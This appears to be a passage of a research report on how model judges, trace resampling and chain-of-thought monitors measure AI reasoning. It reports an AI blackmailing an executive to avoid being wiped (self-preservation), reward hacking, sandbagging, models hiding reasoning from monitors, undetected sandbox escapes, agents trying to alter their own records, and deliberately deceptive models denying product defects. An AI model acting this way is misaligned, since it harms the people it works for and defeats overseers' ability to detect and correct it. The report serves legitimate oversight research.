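### How the judge affects the reliability of a study

The variance in the judges' verdicts on the professor hint can be split into three parts, as for an intraclass correlation (ICC). Differences between traces account for about 6%, which matches the kappa of 0.06. The difference in the judges' overall strictness accounts for about 40%. Disagreement about particular traces, together with any random error, accounts for the remaining 54%.

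In generalizability theory, the judge is another facet. For a study with one wording of the prompt, the absolute coefficient becomes:

item variance / (item variance + judge variance / judges + item-by-judge variance / judges + run variance / runs + rereading variance / readings)

The judge variance measures how much judges differ in strictness, and it can be ignored if only the ranking of the items matters. The rereading variance measures how much a judge's verdict changes when it reads the same text again. "Readings" means all the verdicts for one item. Asking one judge many times reduces only the rereading term.

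A study with a single judge can't separate three sources of error. The judge's strictness shifts the overall rate, its reactions to particular traces look like real differences between traces, and its random errors can make stable explanations look unstable. If a model gives the same explanation in every run and the judge misreads it 10% of the time, 18% of pairs of runs will appear to differ. Researchers can detect these random errors by having the judge read some of the texts twice.

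Collecting more traces doesn't resolve the disagreement between judges. Young's 95% confidence intervals run from 81.9% to 83.3% for the pipeline and from 68.8% to 70.6% for Sonnet. Both margins of error are under one point, but switching judges changes the rate by 13 points.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates variance components for 141 responses to a safety benchmark. The choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the interaction between item and judge contributed another 16.7%. Random variation between repeated calls contributed less than 0.5%. Messing estimates that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49%. *CyclicJudge* (2026) also reports more variance between judges than between repeated generations for all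 five models it tested. Both studies scored answers, and variance between runs could be a larger share for explanations, which can change while the answer stays the same.

Adding judges helps only if they all measure the same thing. Across all five hints, the kappa between the pipeline and Sonnet was 0.28. If other judges disagreed as much, a study would have to average 11 of them to reach a reliability of 0.80, and the average would still mix mention of the hint with dependence on it. Reporting the two rates separately, with several judges for each, would be more useful.

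## Stated motives in a blackmail scenario

A judge can decide whether a trace states a motive, but the stated motive may have had no effect on what the model did. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in a scenario where some models resort to blackmail.

The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a consulting firm. The emails show that the company will wipe Alex in a few minutes, that only the new technology chief, Kyle, can stop this, and that Kyle is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose Kyle unless he cancels the wipe. Its trace may include a sentence such as "My primary goal is survival", which looks like a confession of motive.

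Macar and colleagues argue that one trace can't show whether a stated motive led to the blackmail, because it is only one of many the model could have written. If a trace mentions survival and ends in blackmail, the model might have blackmailed Kyle anyway. To find out, researchers need to know what the model does in traces that don't mention survival.

### Resampling from a sentence

The study used four open-weight reasoning models (two Qwen models, a Llama-based model and DeepSeek-R1) and 20 traces that led to blackmail from each. For every sentence in a trace, the researchers cut the text just before it and had the model continue 100 times, each time with a new sentence in its place. They kept the continuations whose new sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared their outcomes with those when the original sentence stayed. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six categories,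 from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

The importance of a sentence is the difference between the two sets of outcomes:

importance = D(outcomes without the sentence ‖ outcomes with the sentence)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If P is the distribution without the sentence and Q the distribution with it, then:

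D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(outcome) × ln[P(outcome) / Q(outcome)]

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose there are only two outcomes, and the model blackmails Kyle in 60% of continuations with the sentence and 50% without it. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020.

### Ideas that come back

Removing one sentence about survival may not remove the idea, because the model might write something else in its place and bring up survival later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a similar problem with changing single reasoning steps, since the model could often recover the answer from the other steps.

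Macar and colleagues therefore measured resilience, the number of interventions an idea survives. After each cut, they searched the new continuation for the sentence most similar to the original. If the similarity was above a threshold, they cut the text again at that sentence and generated a new continuation, repeating this until no sentence was similar enough. A second version of the importance score, importance++, uses only continuations that contain nothing similar to the original sentence.

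Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four interventions. Their importance++ was about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a change of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points in the blackmail rate if half of the continuations end in blackmail. Planning sentences, such as one proposing an email to Kyle about the affair, were harder to remove and had larger effects. The simpler importance score showed little difference between sentence types, so this difference depends on also removing later repetitions of the sentence's content.

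The researchers also inserted statements about self-preservation into traces, and the blackmail rate hardly changed. Handwritten insertions alone would be weak evidence, because they tend to have little influence on models. Handwritten expressions of doubt, for example, had little effect on blackmail, while similar sentences the model had generated at the same point sometimes eliminated it. But self-preservation statements had almost no effect even when the model had generated them.

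These results are a reason to be cautious about inferring a model's motive from its reasoning trace. The model would probably have threatened Kyle even if it hadn't written that its goal was survival. In the paper's discussion, Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models. In the abstract of the conference version of *Thought Branches*, they go further and conclude that such sentences are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". That conclusion is about the sentences and doesn't establish whether the prospect of being wiped drives the blackmail.

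### How well the method measures small effects

An effect of 0.001 to 0.003 is hard to measure with 100 continuations. If a sentence has no effect and half of the continuations end in blackmail, two sets of 100 will still differ by chance, and the estimated divergence will average about 0.01. The published values are lower, which could happen if the researchers pooled many more continuations or nearly all of them ended the same way, but they don't report enough detail to tell. If nearly all ended in blackmail, no sentence at that point could have had much effect.

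Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, studied this noise in two models with 8 billion parameters. When they drew only a few continuations at each step, the estimated answer probabilities fluctuated from step to step. With hundreds of continuations, the curves were smooth except at a few points where the true probabilities changed sharply. The noise shrank with the square root of the number of continuations, so halving it takes four times as many.

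The resilience scores also depend on what counts as a similar sentence. Macar and colleagues set the threshold at the median similarity but don't specify which pairs of sentences they calculated it from. Half of the pairs fall below the median even if they all express the same idea. Vocabulary could also matter, because a sentence about Kyle and the wipe will easily match others in a trace where both come up repeatedly, whereas an unusual statement about survival and ethics may not. This could explain some of the difference in resilience between motives and plans.

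A resilience of one to four is not especially low in absolute terms. If an idea has the same chance r of returning after each intervention, it survives r / (1 − r) interventions on average. An average of one therefore means that the idea returns half the time, and an average of four means 80% of the time. Statements about survival were easier to remove than other sentences, but the idea still returned often, unless many of the matches were false.

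GPT-4.1-mini also assigned the self-preservation labels. Its instructions allowed one label per sentence and gave self-preservation priority, so a plan that emphasized avoiding the wipe counted as self-preservation. If plans matter, this rule should have raised the measured effect of self-preservation, which makes the low result more convincing. But Macar and colleagues don't report how well the labels agreed with human judgment, and labeling errors would reduce the measured differences between categories.

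In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) object to the KL divergence because it doesn't show whether an outcome became more or less likely. In the blackmail study, a sentence would get a high score in either case. A shift from veiled threats to explicit blackmail would also raise the score, even if the model threatened Kyle equally often. Du and colleagues instead measure a step's "advantage", the probability of a chosen outcome after the step minus the probability before it.

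### Picking out the sentences that matter

Two similar sentences can have very different effects on a model's answer. In one geometry problem that Du and colleagues studied, a small Qwen model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark didn't change the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. The second, about the position of a point, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

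Model judges were poor at finding such steps from the text alone. On a scale that combines how many important steps a judge finds with how many of its picks are right, the best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the limit set by sampling noise. Training helped considerably for traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less for those that ended in a correct one.

A sentence's position in the trace could explain part of this. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used internal activity to estimate when nine open-weight models had settled on an answer. Of the detected mismatches between this activity and the written trace, 58% involved steps written after the estimate had stabilized. If a model mentions survival only after it has settled on blackmail, the sentence will have no effect, although the same words might have mattered earlier.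 A fairer comparison of motives and plans would match them by position and by how undecided the model still was.

Sentences that announce a decision may be more useful to readers. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) placed four reasoning models in five situations where deception is advantageous, such as selling a used car with hidden defects. They generated 50 continuations from each selected point in a trace and looked for single sentences that raised the probability of deception by more than 30 percentage points. Depending on the model, 16 to 58% of the deceptive traces contained such a sentence.

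Merrill and Srivastava then showed people excerpts that stopped just before or just after such a sentence. The majority predicted deception in 26% of cases without the sentence and 79% with it. These readers had an easier task than Du's judges because the researchers had already found the important passage. Still, the result fits the larger effect of planning sentences in the blackmail study, and a trace may be more useful for predicting what a model is about to do than for explaining why.

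In most of these situations, Merrill and Srivastava could identify deception from the facts of the game, for example by comparing the cards a player announced with the cards it played. This avoids some of the errors a model judge can introduce.

### Motives outside the trace

Resampling a trace leaves the prompt and the sentences before the resampling point unchanged. In the blackmail study, every continuation still follows emails announcing that the company will wipe Alex, and this threat could influence the plan even if the trace never mentions survival. If a trace mentions survival three times, researchers learn little about the effect of the first mention by removing the third.

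The model may also write about its survival simply because it is following the prompt's instruction to consider what its situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". Researchers could test the motive more directly by keeping the affair in the emails, removing the wipe, and checking whether blackmail becomes less common.

Internal states can also influence the decision to blackmail. According to IT Brief New Zealand, an earlier unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed an executive in 22% of runs in a similar scenario. Sofroniew and colleagues found that strengthening a desperation signal, which they also linked to cheating on coding tasks, raised the rate, and strengthening a calm signal lowered it. Resampling can't rule out the influence of such a signal, because the signal may be present whichever sentence the model writes.

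Macar and colleagues acknowledge that the text and the internal computation can differ, but consider their result suggestive because a model often has to write out its goals and conclusions to work through a complicated problem. This argument is convincing for a plan that combines facts from several emails, but weaker for a simple aim such as avoiding the wipe, which the model can take directly from the prompt at every step.

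### Hinted traces in unhinted prompts

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study traces that follow a hint without mentioning it. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered each multiple-choice question 100 times with a professor's hint toward a wrong answer and 100 times without it. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

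They then copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on up to the whole trace. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually as they added sentences, with no single sentence responsible for the change.

Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis also indicates that whole traces of this kind can carry a hint's influence. Transplanting a trace sentence by sentence shows how that influence builds up. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They think the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. A monitor that searches such a trace for one false sentence may not find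 any.

An independent rerun, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, found duplicates in the published data, which contained only 38 different questions. It also gave the original model's traces to two smaller models. The table shows how often each model chose the hinted answer. The figures for the original model come from 28 questions that both studies used.

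| Model continuing the trace | No trace | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Original DeepSeek model, 14 billion parameters | 30% | 99% |
| Smaller DeepSeek model, 1.5 billion | 29% | 93% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 31% | 77% |

As a control, the rerun also gave the smaller models traces that had reached the correct answer without a hint. These traces raised the share of correct answers by 57 percentage points for the small DeepSeek model and 48 for Qwen3, similar to the increases in hinted answers. Models therefore tend to give the answer that a trace supports, so a large increase in hinted answers doesn't show that hinted reasoning is unusual.

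The gradual rise also needs a control. Macar and colleagues selected traces that ended in the hinted answer, so the curves were almost certain to finish high. The original model chose that answer about 30% of the time even without a hint, so researchers could transplant unhinted traces that made the same mistake. If the curves for those traces rose just as gradually, the gradual rise would not be specific to hints. The drop in "Wait" is better evidence of nudging because it comes from comparing runs with and without a hint.

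### Reasons that shift with a candidate's name

Like a hint, a name on a résumé can influence a model's decision without the model mentioning it. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They used eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, each with four names typical of Black or White women or men. They generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name.

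Instead of continuing a few traces many times, they continued each trace once from every sentence. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the results:

effect of a group = average of (chance of an interview after the sentence − chance before it)

On one résumé, the model's chance of offering an interview rose by 7.5 percentage points after it wrote that the question was only whether to interview the candidate. On another, noting that the candidate spoke both English and Spanish lowered the chance of an offer by 5.9 points.

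Some effects are hard to guess from the text. Macar and colleagues describe overqualification as a common reason for rejection, but their tables show that "So maybe he's overqualified" raised the chance of an interview by 1.0 to 1.3 points on four résumés. This may be because the measure compares a sentence with what the model might have written instead, so a tentative doubt can help the candidate if the likely alternative was a firm objection.

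The reasons changed with the name, and sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men also tended to raise the chance of an interview, with a correlation of 0.25. The correlation is weak, although noise in the estimated effects probably reduced it. Its direction matches the bias that earlier researchers found in decisions on these prompts.

In a separate analysis without resampling, the researchers estimated that differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, averaged over the eight résumés. The result was statistically significant for five of them. The percentage may be too high because some sentences only announce the decision. Macar and colleagues note that "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect on the decision. If the analysis included groups of sentences like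 this, they would account for part of the name's effect without explaining it.

An auditor would have trouble finding this bias in a single trace, because a remark about a candidate's seniority or language skills may be accurate and still appear more often with one name than another. The auditor would have to vary the name over many runs, as with the customer's postcode in the refund example.

### Budget, difficulty and changing answers

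*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) extends resampling from single sentences to whole traces by estimating the probability of each possible answer at 16-token intervals. Among traces with the same final answer, the correct answer was sometimes the most probable from the start, while in other traces it became the most probable only late or lost that position for a while. In the blackmail scenario, the same method could show whether a professional appeal was more probable at first and when blackmail became more probable.

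Across 16 models and four sets of questions, about 64% of the variance in when a trace settled on an answer was among traces from the same model and set. But the researchers generated only one trace per question, so this figure includes differences between questions and doesn't measure how much repeated runs of one question vary. They also estimated the probability of each answer from only 16 continuations at each point. When two answers are equally likely, two such estimates will differ by about 14 percentage points on average even if the true probability hasn't changed, so some of the change they measured is noise.

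Limiting the length of continuations can also create the false impression of a breakthrough in the reasoning. Suppose a model needs 3,000 tokens to solve a problem, but researchers allow each continuation only 1,000. Continuations from early cuts will fail because too much work remains, and the success rate will jump once the cut is late enough for the remaining work to fit within the limit.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, controlled for this by letting models restart from scratch with the same total number of tokens. Among 178 combinations of mathematics problem and small model, only one met the criteria for a partial trace that gave the model access to a solution it couldn't reach by restarting. Still, continuing the trace worked better than restarting in all nine cases where Bulut could compare the two exactly.

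The difficulty of a problem can also be mistaken for information about a particular run. Bulut trained a probe to predict from the first four tokens of a trace whether the answer would be correct. Across problems, it ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 85% of the time. When both attempts were at the same problem, it did so only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, which means it had mostly learned which problems were hard.

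Macar and colleagues largely avoided the difficulty problem in the blackmail study by comparing continuations of the same trace under the same prompt. A length limit could still affect the results if some continuations ended before the model wrote its email to Kyle. A planning sentence late in the trace might then appear to cause blackmail partly because the model had enough room after it to carry out the threat.

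## Monitoring reasoning traces at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute

The blackmail study shows why it is risky to infer a motive from a single trace, but a company that wants to stop an agent in time usually has only one. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI already uses chain-of-thought monitoring on its frontier models and internal agents. What a monitor can catch depends on how often the model writes down the relevant reasoning, which can change between runs and between generations of models.

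### The case for reading traces

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) argues for monitoring reasoning traces. Its authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government research body) and other organizations. It is a position paper with no experiments of its own, and it gives two reasons why traces may reveal misbehavior.

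Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's reasoning to appear in its trace. The first is that models need the trace for hard tasks. Nearly all frontier models use the transformer architecture, which passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can't move from a later layer back to an earlier one unless the model writes a token, which then becomes input for the next step. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace. The second reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit less dependable, because a model might lose it if training rewards short traces or if the model learns that someone is reading.

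Repeated runs can help show whether a model needs to write out its reasoning to carry out a plan or does so out of habit. If the model carries out the same plan even once without writing the reasoning down, the writing was optional. But even if the reasoning appears in all of 50 traces, the model could still be writing it out of habit.

Even when a model needs the trace, it may write down only the harmless-looking steps, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that a trace with no signs of misbehavior is not strong evidence of safety when the task doesn't require a trace. They recommend that developers measure how well monitoring works on each model, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it.

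### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI published a definition of monitorability and a score for it in December 2025, and Guan and colleagues released code and most of the test data in April 2026. Under this definition, an agent is monitorable if a monitor can use its reasoning trace to predict a property of its behavior, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. This requires the trace to contain the relevant information and the monitor to understand it.

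This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. In their example, an agent does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is incomplete, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can follow the calculation.

The score, g-mean², multiplies the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags by the share of other runs that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of misbehaving runs and 5% of other runs scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags every run scores zero.

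In some of OpenAI's tests, as in the hint test, researchers change the prompt and check whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the model. They sample each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. If the model gives the hinted answer in 60% of runs with the hint and 20% without it, the effect is 40 percentage points, so the hint accounts for about two thirds of the hinted answers in runs that include it (0.40 / 0.60). The score uses this ratio to correct for answers that switch by chance.

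Estimates from 30 runs are still noisy. If a behavior occurs half the time with or without a change, the difference between two sets of 30 runs has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. OpenAI originally kept every problem with a positive estimated effect, so it kept about half of the problems where the true effect was zero. The average estimated effect for those problems would be about 10 points.

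In one case, this noise looked like a loss of monitorability. The monitorability score on a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, dropped late in a training run. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and that the score was counting ordinary wrong answers as deliberate mistakes the monitor had missed.

They split the 30 runs in each condition, using 18 to decide whether a problem shows a clear effect and the other 12 to calculate the score, so a lucky result in the first group can't inflate the score. After about training step 600, too few problems qualified under this rule for OpenAI to report a score. The rule also discards many real effects. If a change raises a behavior from 20% to 50%, the problem passes the first check only about half the time.

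Although OpenAI samples each problem many times, g-mean² doesn't show whether a monitor misses some runs of every problem or all runs of certain problems. Reporting the catch rate for each problem would show which.

### What changes monitorability

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how training and design affect two easier-to-measure quantities. One is how much a model can do without writing a trace. The other is controllability, the model's ability to follow instructions about what to include in or leave out of its trace. A high value of either suggests that a model could misbehave without leaving written evidence.

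OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links a model's ability to work without a trace to lower perplexity in its base model, which means better text prediction before any further training. Some architectural changes also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. The researchers call this ability and controllability imperfect proxies but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

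The link with perplexity is troubling because developers try to lower perplexity in every new base model. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks all frontier developers to publish their own figures.

This finding on controllability contrasts with OpenAI's finding in March 2026 that controllability was low in frontier models and, in open-weight models, fell quickly with more post-training. Eight months later, reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, was one of the things that could raise it. The two studies may have covered different models and methods, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but a developer can't assume that an earlier trend will hold for the next model.

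Both proxies measure what a model can do. A highly controllable model might still write down its intentions in nearly every ordinary run, and only repeated runs without special instructions would show how often it does.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, as the degree to which overseers can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence, so the trace is only one source. On 2 December 2026, the institute published results from its pre-release tests of frontier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

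凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any work that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI found these omissions only when it told models what to leave out, and has no figures on how common they are in normal use.

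In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can access and do, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried. Earlier models were below 15%, and a newer model that AISI calls DERWENT reached 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

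The 45% excludes refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. Across all runs, it got out undetected about 16% of the time (0.36 × 0.45). An earlier model that never refused and succeeded in just under 15% of its runs would have had almost the same overall rate. The success rate excluding refusals is better evidence of ability, while the overall rate is better evidence of what a model would do if asked.

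The news report does not give the number of runs per task or any margins of error. With 50 attempts per model, the margin around 45% would be about 14 percentage points either way, and the difference between Mythos 5.2 and DERWENT could easily be due to chance. With 500 attempts, the margin would be about 4 points and the difference would be clear.

Some results also suggest that monitoring can change the trace. In 96% of the runs in one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told about a monitor. Whether the model expects its reasoning to be read is therefore another variable in the measurement.

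AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### Stopping an action

In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguished three oversight tasks: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Reasoning traces can help with all three, but variation between runs affects each one differently.

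A live monitor has to judge each run on its own. If one run contains a plan to delete a customer's files and the next doesn't, the monitor should detect that difference, so it would be wrong to treat it as error or average it out.

Suppose an agent writes down a bad intention in 40% of the runs in which it has one, and the monitor flags 90% of those. The monitor then catches 0.40 × 0.90 = 36% of cases. Having several judges read the trace could raise the 90% but not the 40%.

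Google has published an example of the written share falling. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the company's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run where training put direct pressure on the traces. The share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. A monitor that caught 90% of the mentioned hacks would have gone from catching 80% of all hacks to catching 57%.

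Running the same request five times would expose the invented agent's intention at least once in 89% of cases (1 − 0.64⁵), but usually after the agent has acted. The false alarms also add up. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs, it will flag at least one of five harmless runs about 10% of the time. Requiring two flags reduces this problem:

| Rule | Bad intention noticed | False alarm |
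|---|---|---|
| A flag on the only run | 36% | 2% |
| At least one flag in five runs | 89% | 10% |
| At least two flags in five runs | 59% | 0.4% |

These figures assume that the intention is present in every rerun and that the agent is equally likely to mention it each time. If the agent has the intention in only one run out of ten, each rerun has a 3.6% chance of exposing it, and five reruns together have a 17% chance.

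Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if rerunning the agent takes few resources. An operator could discard each flagged run and let the agent try again. This works if the agent rarely has bad intentions, but fails if it has them on every run. The operator would then keep discarding runs until one didn't mention the intention, and the harmful action would always go ahead. The operator therefore needs to count the flags on discarded runs as evidence against the agent.

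### Estimating a tendency

An auditor checking a model before release wants to know how it usually behaves, so here the differences between runs count as error, and more runs reduce that error. If a particular reason appears in none of 100 independent runs, the 95% upper limit on how often the model mentions it is still about 3%, because at that rate 100 runs would contain no mention about 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a mention.

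The upper limit on the rate of bad intentions is higher. If only 40% of them appear in the reasoning trace and the monitor flags 90% of those, then 100 runs without a flag are compatible with a bad intention in up to about 8% of runs (0.03 / 0.36). At a million requests a day, that would be up to about 80,000 requests with a bad intention.

An audit also needs several wordings, and the AISI results suggest comparing runs in which the model has information about the monitor with runs in which it doesn't.

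### Explaining a past decision

An investigator who wants to know why an agent deleted a file last week should start with the stored trace, because its text was part of the input when the agent chose to delete the file. An explanation sampled now can't have influenced that choice. Even if a deterministic system reproduces the old trace exactly, this only confirms what the record already contains.

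How much a stored trace tells the investigator depends on whether it mentions a motive. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that a bad intention lay behind the deletion, and the monitor has the same error rates as before. A flag raises that chance to 67%:

0.10 × 0.36 / (0.10 × 0.36 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.67

If a trace is not flagged, the chance falls only to 7%. It would fall to 2% if the model wrote down 90% of its bad intentions instead of 40%. The decline in monitorability that AISI describes would therefore make unflagged traces less reassuring, but a trace that openly states a plan could still be good evidence.

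The stored trace is useful only if the agent can't edit it. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to alter their own activity records, but the evaluation organization METR found no evidence that any had succeeded in altering their reasoning.

New runs can still suggest factors to test, such as the customer's postcode in the refund example. If a test shows that a factor generally affects the model, it becomes more plausible that the factor also mattered last week.

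### Training traces to be more informative

If training can make traces less useful to a monitor, it may also be able to make them more useful. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model for traces that help predict its output. The reward doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model doesn't learn to please or evade a particular monitor.

The method samples several traces and outputs for each prompt, then calculates how probable each output is after its own trace and after the others:

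reward = [log P(output | prompt, own trace) − log average P(output | prompt, each trace)] / length of output

Suppose the shop's model writes four traces about the kettle, two supporting a refund and two opposing it. The probability of a refund is 0.9 after each of the first two and 0.1 after each of the others, so the average is 0.5. Ignoring the division by length, a trace that leads to a refund has a reward of ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59. If all four traces support a refund, the average is 0.9 and the reward is ln(0.9 / 0.9) = 0.

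The researchers give more weight to the least informative traces. They also penalize the model for changing which outputs follow from a given trace, to stop it from developing a private code.

They tested the method on three models whose traces earlier training had made less useful. One was a large open-weight model that had learned to write shorter traces. A judge model rated the traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability, and the average score on a set of hard science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of the loss, or about 0.18 points, and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On two other sets, it recovered 42% and 24% of the loss.

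The effects were larger where a model had learned to hide misbehavior.

| Test | Misbehavior before | Misbehavior after | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing visible coding tests without solving the task | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Denying a known product defect to customers | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

In the coding test, undetected misbehavior fell from about 85% of responses to 17%. Most of this drop came from the model misbehaving less often, since the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cases. In the product-defect test, undetected denials fell from about 34% to 2%. Researchers had deliberately made the models in both tests deceptive, and Anwar and colleagues say the method has not yet been shown to work on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

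The reward does not directly encourage a model to give the same reasons each time. In the kettle example, four traces that all lead to a refund earn no reward, whether they give one reason or four. Training increases the difference between the variation in outputs across runs and the variation that remains once the trace is known. A model can raise this difference by following its trace more closely or by making its runs differ more. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), a later summary of the work, reports more consistency between trace and output, which is different from consistency between runs.

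Some published results suggest less variation between runs. On the science questions, the researchers also took the worst rating among four traces for each question and averaged these ratings. The training recovered 61% of the loss on this measure, so it probably narrowed the gap between typical and poor traces.

The test with product defects allows a similar check on behavior. Before the training, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of runs, and in 91.6% of scenarios it denied the defect at least once in four runs. The second figure would be 96% if denial were equally likely in every scenario, so denial varied mostly between runs of the same scenario. After the training, the figures were 24.5% and 43.0%, while equal likelihood would have made the second figure 67%. Denial then depended more on the scenario and less on chance than before. Neither result shows whether the model's reasons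 became more stable.

Another kind of training may reduce variation more directly. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make models' reasoning traces more monitorable, even without rewarding monitorability. The gains coincided with lower entropy in the responses, and the researchers think the models settled on narrower, more predictable patterns of reasoning. But if such a pattern leaves out the real reason for an answer, the model will leave it out every time, so rerunning the request won't reveal it.

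More informative traces also don't necessarily contain better reasons. An earlier study of the same reward, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), warns that training could lead a model to repeat its output in the trace. For example, the trace "I will approve the refund" predicts the decision perfectly without giving a reason for it. The newer study's completeness ratings offer some protection against this, but they come from a single judge model.

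### When an agent acts differently each time

An agent's actions also vary between runs, and an overseer can measure this without trusting anything the agent writes. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had agents based on four models answer 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. Each agent answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, using an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per question, depending on the model.

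The agent's answers were more often right when it behaved consistently. Accuracy was 82 to 87% when ten runs produced at most two different sequences, and 41 to 65% when they produced four or more. For three models that also rated their own confidence, agreement between runs was a better guide to errors than the ratings. Ranking answers by agreement placed a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 65 to 74% of the time, compared with 48 to 55% for the ratings, which is close to chance.

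Mehta then let the agents answer only when three runs agreed. For three of the four models, this raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points, to 87 or 88%, but the agents answered only 54 to 62% of the questions. The fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, gained only about one point. Taking a majority vote on every question raised accuracy by at most 2 points, because the agents often repeated the same error.

Part of the relationship between variation and errors comes from difficulty, since hard questions produce more of both. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, variation still correlated negatively with correctness for Gemini (−0.49), GPT-5 (−0.16) and Llama 3.1 70B (−0.16), but the correlation was about zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude was the most consistent of the four models, and 61% of its errors came on questions where its behavior hardly varied, compared with 25% for Llama. Variation may therefore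 become a weaker warning of errors as agents become more consistent.

An operator could still use it to decide which tasks a person should check, though this would require running each task several times. It would be much less useful for detecting bad intentions. Mehta measured wrong answers, and an agent that pursued the same harmful goal in every run could look consistent.
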